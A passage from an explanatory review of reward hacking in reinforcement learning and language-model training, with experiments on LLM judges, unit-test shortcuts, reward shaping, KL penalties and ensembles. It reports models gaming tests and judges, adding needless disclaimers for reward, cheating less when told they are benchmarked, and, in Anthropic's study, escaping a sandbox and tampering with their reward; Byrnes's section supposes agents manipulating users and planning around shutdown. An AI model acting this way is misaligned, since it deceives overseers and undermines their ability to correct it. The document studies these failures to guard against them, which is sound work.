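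They also prove an upper limit in a simplified model, where the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. The average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy that training allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are best. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

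The experiments selected among answers that a fixed policy had already written. They did not train a policy, and training could have produced answers unlike any in the sample.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often replace the reward model with a general-purpose language model that judges answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, according to this judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions from other collections, using both the training judge and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much.

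On the medical questions, both judges at first agreed that the largest model was improving. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score went on rising to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Smaller models followed the same course:

| Questions | Parameters (billions) | Peak score from stronger judge | Average score in steps 400–600 | Criteria that only the training judge accepted |
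|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | 4 | 27.9% | 23.2% | 47.1% |
| Medical | 1.7 | 19.8% | 16.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific | 8 | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Scientific | 4 | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.7% |
| Scientific | 1.7 | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.3% |

Constant generosity in the training judge would not explain this, because it would raise one curve but could not make the other fall. Yang and colleagues blame criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy list can satisfy such a criterion wherever it appears, whatever the answer says. The stronger judge is still a language model, though, and its errors might also change as the policy changes.

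Optimising a proxy reward can make a model worse almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, a tiny fraction of the distances in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In a larger test of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

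### Rewards that a computer can check

For some tasks a program can check the result, so training needs no model of human judgement. A coding agent can earn its reward by passing unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Flattery works less well on tests than on a judge, but tests are also a proxy for what the user wants. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to pass an incomplete set of tests while its real score collapsed.

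The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models report similar problems in their own training. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a model with unit-test rewards and measured it on three versions of SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. An automatic monitor flagged attempts that used shortcuts, such as looking up the published solution:

| Version | Passed the tests | Passed with a flagged shortcut | Passed without one |
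|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 77.8% | 41.4% | 36.5% |
| Multilingual | 74.5% | 23.8% | 50.7% |
| Pro | 54.0% | 20.6% | 33.4% |

On the Verified version, more than half of the apparent successes involved a shortcut. Late in training, the overall pass rate stayed high while the share of passes without a shortcut fell sharply. The model also seems to have learned shortcuts in place of real skill. When the team penalised shortcuts during training, it passed an average of 60.5 per cent of tasks without one, compared with 40.2 per cent when there was no penalty. These figures depend on the monitor, which may miss some shortcuts and flag some legitimate work.

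The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task did not need it. It also looked at how often different shortcuts passed in the training data. Attempts that tampered with the testing machinery passed 41 per cent of the time, below the average of 60 per cent. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72 per cent of the time. These retrieval attempts made up only about 4 per cent of the total, but further training was likely to make them more common.

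Judges that saw only a web page's code and screenshots gave longer code higher scores, so models learned to write longer and longer code. The Qwen Team concludes that, for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. If this is right, one of Leike and colleagues' two assumptions is failing in a field where progress has been especially fast.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar problems in training its Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed training from a version saved three days earlier.

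In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and checked them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors, so flawed environments had stayed in use longer than they should have.

To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its restricted computing environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic therefore suspects that flawed environments contributed to real incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to computer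 systems, but does not think they were the only cause. In September, Anthropic added that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

The newest models appear to cheat less. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar result from an unfinished benchmark, where Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30 per cent.

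But a lower rate in tests may not mean a lower rate elsewhere. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding task not designed to catch cheating. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

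Ordinary benchmark scores cannot settle the question, because cheating can raise them too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites earlier work showing that cheating alone can produce near-perfect scores on some major benchmarks.

### When the teacher leaves

Children also learn from other people's approval, and much of what they learn lasts when nobody is watching. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a simple model of how this might work. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a green square and three obstacles. It loses 0.045 in reward for every step forward. While a caregiver is present, the agent receives a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, and then a new grid appears.

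After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the green square, because walking there still lowers its reward and arriving no longer adds any.

A second kind of agent uses the caregiver's rewards to train an **internalised social reward** model, a network that predicts how the caregiver would reward each action in each situation. When the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions replace the missing rewards. These agents kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

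Some agents trained with the caregiver in grids with one obstacle and then moved to grids with five. Those that kept learning from their internal reward did better than those that stopped learning, and nearly as well as agents that still had a caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an internal reward may carry over to new places more easily than a policy because it only has to distinguish good actions, while a policy has to produce a whole route.

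The approved behaviour can even be helping someone else. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square, which was possible only if the agent first moved a boulder out of the way. The agent kept moving boulders for the other player after the caregiver left.

This depends on how good the internal model is. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on only a twelfth of the data, the agents' internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agents reached the green square less often. They had learned to walk in loops that the model mistakenly scored as rewarding. The gains and losses in Ackley and Littman's signal cancel over a round trip, but they need not cancel when a network scores each action separately, so a small error can add reward on every lap.

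A caregiver can also teach the wrong lesson by rewarding at the wrong moment. The caregiver might naturally praise the agent as soon as it has moved the boulder, and the agent might then learn that moving boulders is the goal. Marklund and colleagues' agents made the same mistake when they were rewarded for a means as if it were an end.

More time with the caregiver makes the internal model more accurate. In the experiments, doubling the number of rewards it learned from cut its error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a learner is ready for independence once the burden of further feedback would outweigh the improvement. The learner could not use its internal reward to judge when it had reached this point, because that reward also rose in agents that were walking in circles.

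## Ways to keep the evaluation signal tied to outcomes

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for riding towards a goal and no punishment for riding away from it. The cyclist could therefore collect reward by riding in loops. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

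Designers can guard against such failures by choosing a suitable form for the reward, limiting how training uses it, or correcting it as results come in. All three still require some reliable information about outcomes.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Klassen gives a simplified version of the cyclist's problem. Every step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step forwards, a step forwards earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist can go back and forth for ever and gain 1 point per round trip. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

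Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method called **potential-based shaping**. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher the closer the agent is to success. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A designer can assign each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged for any reward function. They also proved that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this unless the designer knows something about the environment's dynamics and reward function.

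The proof, as Klassen sets it out, starts from the Bellman equation, which links each entry in the best possible Q-learning table to the entries for the next state:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the states s′ that the action may lead to. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the task with F added. In this equation, the value of every action in state s is lower by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

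For a single episode, a telescoping sum leads to the same conclusion. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potentials in between cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

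A tree can serve as a hint in this way. Suppose γ is 0.99, and the designer gives a potential of 1 to being in a tree and 0 to being in the meadow or dead:

| What the agent does | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Moves from the meadow to a tree | +0.99 |
| Stays in the tree | −0.01 |
| Moves from the tree to the meadow | −1 |
| Dies in the tree | −1 |

An agent that starts in the meadow, enters a tree and later leaves it gets a discounted total of 0 from these rewards, however long it stays. The total is also 0 if it never leaves, because the small losses from staying gradually cancel the 0.99 it gained on entering. A plain bonus of 1 for every step in a tree would give an agent that never left a discounted total of about 100. Setting the potential to zero at death also matters, because an agent that starved in the tree on the twentieth step would come out 0.82 ahead if it kept the tree's potential.

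The hint is still useful because the agent gets 0.99 as soon as it enters a tree, without having to meet a predator first. Its best long-run policy depends on the base reward the designer started with. If that is 1 for every step the agent is alive, the best policy still includes leaving the tree to eat.

The guarantee is of little use without a sound base reward. Ackley and Littman's agents received only the change in their evaluation, which is the shaping formula with γ at 1 and a base reward of 0. That base reward ranks all policies equally, so there was no useful ranking to preserve. Müller and Kudenko (2025) similarly note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in tasks with a goal, the incentive to finish there and not in some other final state has to come from the base reward. The theorem also assumes a learner that takes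 future rewards into account. An agent that judged each move only by its immediate reward would still learn not to leave the tree.

Shaping can also fail to speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping a Q-learner is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to its starting table entries. A potential is therefore an initial guess that experience can correct, unlike the 1991 agents' fixed evaluations. But its effect depends on the starting values it is added to. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of each state. The agent learned quickly when its table entries started at 0, but it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

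Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the method on agents with neural networks. Each agent had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a line of lava. It could see only nearby squares, and stepping into the lava ended the episode without a reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest safe path. A third kind of extra reward paid for getting closer in a straight line and charged nothing for moving away, as in the cyclist's case. These are the averages of ten runs each:

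| Extra reward | Success rate averaged over training | Early training episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 22.5% |
| Potential, straight line | 45% | 53.3% |
| Potential, shortest path | 84% | 28.9% |
| Pay for approach only | 0% | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential helped because agents without it often failed to find the gap. The difference between the straight-line potential and no extra reward could be due to chance, but the increase in early deaths follows from the formula for the potential. Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the lava, as a final state, also had a potential of 0. With the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway across earned an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards for dying and for succeeding were equal, so dying was never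 the best policy, but the agents needed time to learn this.

Agents rewarded only for approaching did not learn the task in any of 20 runs, ten with lava and ten with an ordinary wall. Even the shortest-path potential had a problem that Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not explain. In the easier wall task, when agents could see less of the grid, three of ten runs with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without extra rewards succeeded.

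Designers often add rewards that lack the protected form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its own extra rewards, which a language model wrote, lack it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Limiting how far training can go

Shaping leaves any errors in the base reward where they are. When that reward comes from a learned model with unknown errors, developers often limit how far training can change the policy. They usually do this by maximising

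average reward − β × KL

This is the trade-off from the flashy-answer example, with β in place of λ. In that example, a strong penalty led to the best answers and a weak one led to the worst.

In the tree model, such a penalty protects the agent only if its starting policy is safe and β is large enough. Suppose an agent starts by spending half its steps in the tree, where its reward is 1 per step. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is then to spend a share of e^(1/β) / (1 + e^(1/β)) there. With β at 2, this share is 62 per cent, which is close to the level at which agents live longest. With β at 0.5, it is 88 per cent, and the agent starves. But if the meadow has only half as much food, an agent can safely spend at most a third of its time in the tree. The starting policy already exceeds that limit, and the penalty only keeps the agent close to that policy, so no value of β will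 save it.

Developers can also stop training early. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise online posts and measured quality with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had done. Quality peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, while the score from the training reward model kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have kept the improvement, but developers would have needed a second measure of quality to identify the peak.

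Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared what a KL penalty costs with what it prevents. They trained small language models on school maths problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the answers. In others, a language model judged them. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained models solved:

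| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty mostly hindered training, and some developers now omit it for such tasks. When the judge scored them, training without the penalty almost destroyed the larger model's ability. Models learned to get undeserved credit by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge had access to the correct answer.

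Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the training gradient. This steers training away from policies whose reward would change a lot if the policy changed slightly. Many exploits are probably of this kind, since adding a few brackets to an answer shouldn't make it much better. The method offers less protection against an error that covers a wide range of answers, such as a judge that accepts anything written in a confident tone. The researchers warn that their method could even lead a policy towards such an error, though they did not see this happen.

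They also tried resetting the reference point, so that the KL penalty measured distance from a recent policy instead of the original one. With resets, the gold model rated 78 per cent of one summarisation model's summaries above the reference summaries, up from 62 per cent. A weaker penalty without resets did not do as well, so distance from the starting policy is evidently not the only factor.

Another option is to limit the reward itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends this because very high scores can stop reflecting quality. It subtracts a reference answer's score from the score of the policy's answer and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains little by pushing a high score higher. However, a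 bad answer that gets the highest score still gets the highest reward.

### Combining several reward models

A single score doesn't show how reliable it is. Developers can train several reward models, called an **ensemble**, and treat disagreement between their scores as a sign of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine the scores: using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It adds that researchers have mostly presented these as rules of thumb, with little guidance on which to choose.

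Here is how the three rules would treat some invented scores, with the variance multiplied by 1:

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Unusual, models disagree | 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Bad, models share an error | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The mean ranks the unusual answer above the ordinary one, and the two cautious rules reverse that order. None of the three rules detects the problem with the last answer. Ono and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and others that found this problem in practice, where policies exploited irrelevant features that all the reward models had learned to score highly. Models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share errors, because a bias in the data, such as one towards long answers, will affect all of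 them.

Ono and colleagues compared their method, SignCert-PO, which uses one reward model, with an ensemble of three reward models, which used the mean of their scores minus the variance. In the training algorithm they used, an answer becomes more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move an answer to the other side of the average. If that change is tiny, SignCert-PO reduces or even reverses the answer's effect on training.

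The results are the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer written by a person:

| Task and policy | Before training | Standard training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
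| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On the instruction task, standard training with a single reward model made both models worse. The ensemble of reward models prevented most or all of this decline but did not improve on the original models. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than standard training every time. To keep the total size similar, each member of the ensemble was smaller than the single reward model, but using larger members did not help the smallest policy.

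SignCert-PO's developers produced these results, and several of the ensemble's figures come from a single run. They also used the gold model to choose the best settings for every method, which a developer without a gold model could not do. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because quality collapsed when the penalty was very weak. It would presumably also miss errors that the reward model made consistently, since no small change would reverse the score.

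### Collecting new judgements

Developers can correct a reward model's errors, rather than only being cautious about them, by asking people to compare answers from the current policy and retraining the reward model on those comparisons.

The new comparisons cover the answers that training has made common. In the earlier example, the starting policy gave the flashy answer 2 per cent of the time, so about 40 of every 1,000 comparisons would include it. Once training had raised its share to 23 per cent, about 407 would include it. A reward model that previously had little data on flashy answers could then learn how people rate them.

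Ackermann and colleagues point out that collecting new comparisons can be costly. Ono and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative that keeps the old comparisons and gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's answers. This cannot help with kinds of answers missing from the old comparisons. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a method called Cooper, which trains the policy and the reward model together so that the reward model does not stay fixed while the policy changes.

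Training on more comparisons brings the reward model closer to people's choices, including their mistakes. If a flashy answer fools most people, more comparisons will only reinforce the high score the reward model gives it. Correcting such errors requires information about later outcomes, such as whether advice worked.

### Agents that revise their own rewards

Richard Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* describes a simulation in which later consequences correct the rewards. The simulation uses an algorithm called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation). Its creatures, called Ents, eat plants, reproduce and live for up to about 200 seconds. They share one policy, which keeps learning from the experience of every Ent.

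An Ent's reward has seven parts: food, offspring, pain and four kinds of item or service that it can exchange with others. Each part has a coefficient that sets how much it counts. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When an Ent gives birth, the program does the following for every part except pain:

1. It compares the reward the mother has collected so far with the amount expected at her age.
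2. If she has collected more than expected, it slightly raises both the coefficient and the expectation.
3. If she has collected less, it lowers both.
4. It passes the new values on to the child.

On its own, this rule would reinforce any habit, good or bad. A mother who collects many useless objects has children who find those objects more rewarding. Differences in the number of children correct this. Suppose half the mothers collect more than expected and have one child each, while the other half collect less and have three each. Three-quarters of the next generation then inherit a lower reward for collecting. Bailey calls this process a majority vote.

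To test RULE, Bailey gave the Ents a harmful preference. They started with a reward of 0.3 for each coin they picked up, as much as for a unit of food, although coins had no use and collecting them took time away from eating and reproducing. When 30 or fewer coins fell every ten seconds, the population coped. At 50 or more it always died out. In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 and rose steadily, reaching either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. The table gives the number of populations that survived:

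| What could change | Faster rise in coins | Slower rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and inherited bodily traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Policy, rewards and bodily traits | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards delayed extinction by more than half but never prevented it. When rewards could change, the coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04. The surviving Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

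When coins increased quickly, populations died out if bodily traits such as size could also evolve. Bailey suggests that harmful variations weakened these populations before their rewards had adapted. Speed also mattered when the coins were poisonous. Nine of 12 populations survived a weak poison that increased slowly, but none of 12 survived a stronger poison that increased faster.

Batali and Grundy argued that the revisions need something fixed to guide them. Bailey fixed the coefficient for pain, which included injury and early death, at −1 to set the scale of the other coefficients. But most of the information about which habits were harmful came from which Ents had children. An Ent that died before giving birth contributed nothing to the revision, so RULE corrects a population over many births, and the correction may come too late for any one individual.

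RULE also cannot invent a new kind of reward. Ents that had never seen coins started with a coin coefficient close to zero. They ignored ordinary coins but learned to value coins that gave them energy and made them more fertile. They could learn this only because Bailey had already put a coin term in the formula.

### Adjusting rewards from user feedback

In "The Era of Experience", the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a similar arrangement for future AI agents, with user feedback in place of births. Steven Byrnes quotes their proposal at length in his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

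In one proposed design, a neural network calculates the agent's reward from measurements of the world, and the user's goal determines which measurements count. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For learning Spanish, it might use exam results. The system adjusts the network according to how satisfied the user reports being. The agent thus learns quickly from plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback corrects which ones are used. This resembles the search for an optimal reward function, with the user's satisfaction as the standard.

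Silver gives the example of an agent that makes too many paperclips. Once people showed signs of distress, the system would choose a different combination of rewards. He doesn't claim to have the answers, and he says that making this safe will take a lot of research.

Byrnes's main objection is that adjusting the reward helps only if one of the available rewards is good. He imagines a system with 100 adjustable weights on measurements such as body mass index, company profits and "likes". If every setting of the weights leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing between them cleverly doesn't help. For example, an agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Lowering the weight on steps would make this less attractive, but it would also make real walking less rewarding, because the tracker records both in the same way.

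The same limit applied to selection in the 1991 simulation, where no weights in a single-layer network could make the liking for trees depend on hunger.

Byrnes argues that adding the user's feedback to the reward does not solve the problem, because a capable agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. He accepts that developers can currently fix most bad rewards by switching the agent off, changing something and trying again, but he worries about agents that can foresee this and plan around it.

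Byrnes thinks a good reward probably exists, but that nobody knows how to write it. His argument is strongest for very capable agents. RULE shows that the two-level idea can work for simple agents when the formula already contains suitable parts. But RULE failed when harm grew faster than the rewards could adapt, and a fast-learning agent with a slow or busy user could have the same problem.

### Checks for a new reward model

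Before relying on a reward model, developers should test it on answers from policies stronger than the ones that produced its training data. Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to start. In the flashy answer example, someone who reads ten randomly sampled answers has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no flashy ones. If they instead generate 100 answers and read only the one with the highest score, that answer will be flashy 87 per cent of the time.

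This finds only flaws that appear in answers the current policy sometimes gives. To look for other flaws, developers can train a trial policy to exploit the reward model, using a larger network, longer training and little or no KL penalty. People should then examine its highest-scoring answers. If the trial policy can take actions as well as write, developers should run it in an isolated environment.

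Other checks need no extra training. Developers can change an answer's length, layout or tone without changing its content and see whether the score moves. With an ensemble, they should look especially for changes that move all the scores in the same direction. For an agent that takes many steps, they can calculate the total reward for going in a circle, for doing nothing and for ending the episode early. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, this would have exposed the problem with the bonus, which rewarded only moves towards the goal. Moving back and forth between two squares for ever earned about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

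Once training begins, developers need to test the reward model's accuracy regularly on the current policy's answers. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under standard training fell towards 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A test on old comparisons would have missed this fall, because those answers do not change as the policy does. Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient grew as a model began to exploit its judge. A sudden rise is a good reason to read some answers, though a steady gradient does not rule out exploitation.

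Developers should keep at least one measure of quality out of training. Using it to choose settings or decide when to stop also puts some optimisation pressure on it, so the final test needs fresh judgements or real results. Developers should measure how long they take to notice a problem, collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. If the policy can change substantially in that time, they should pause its training until the new reward model is ready.
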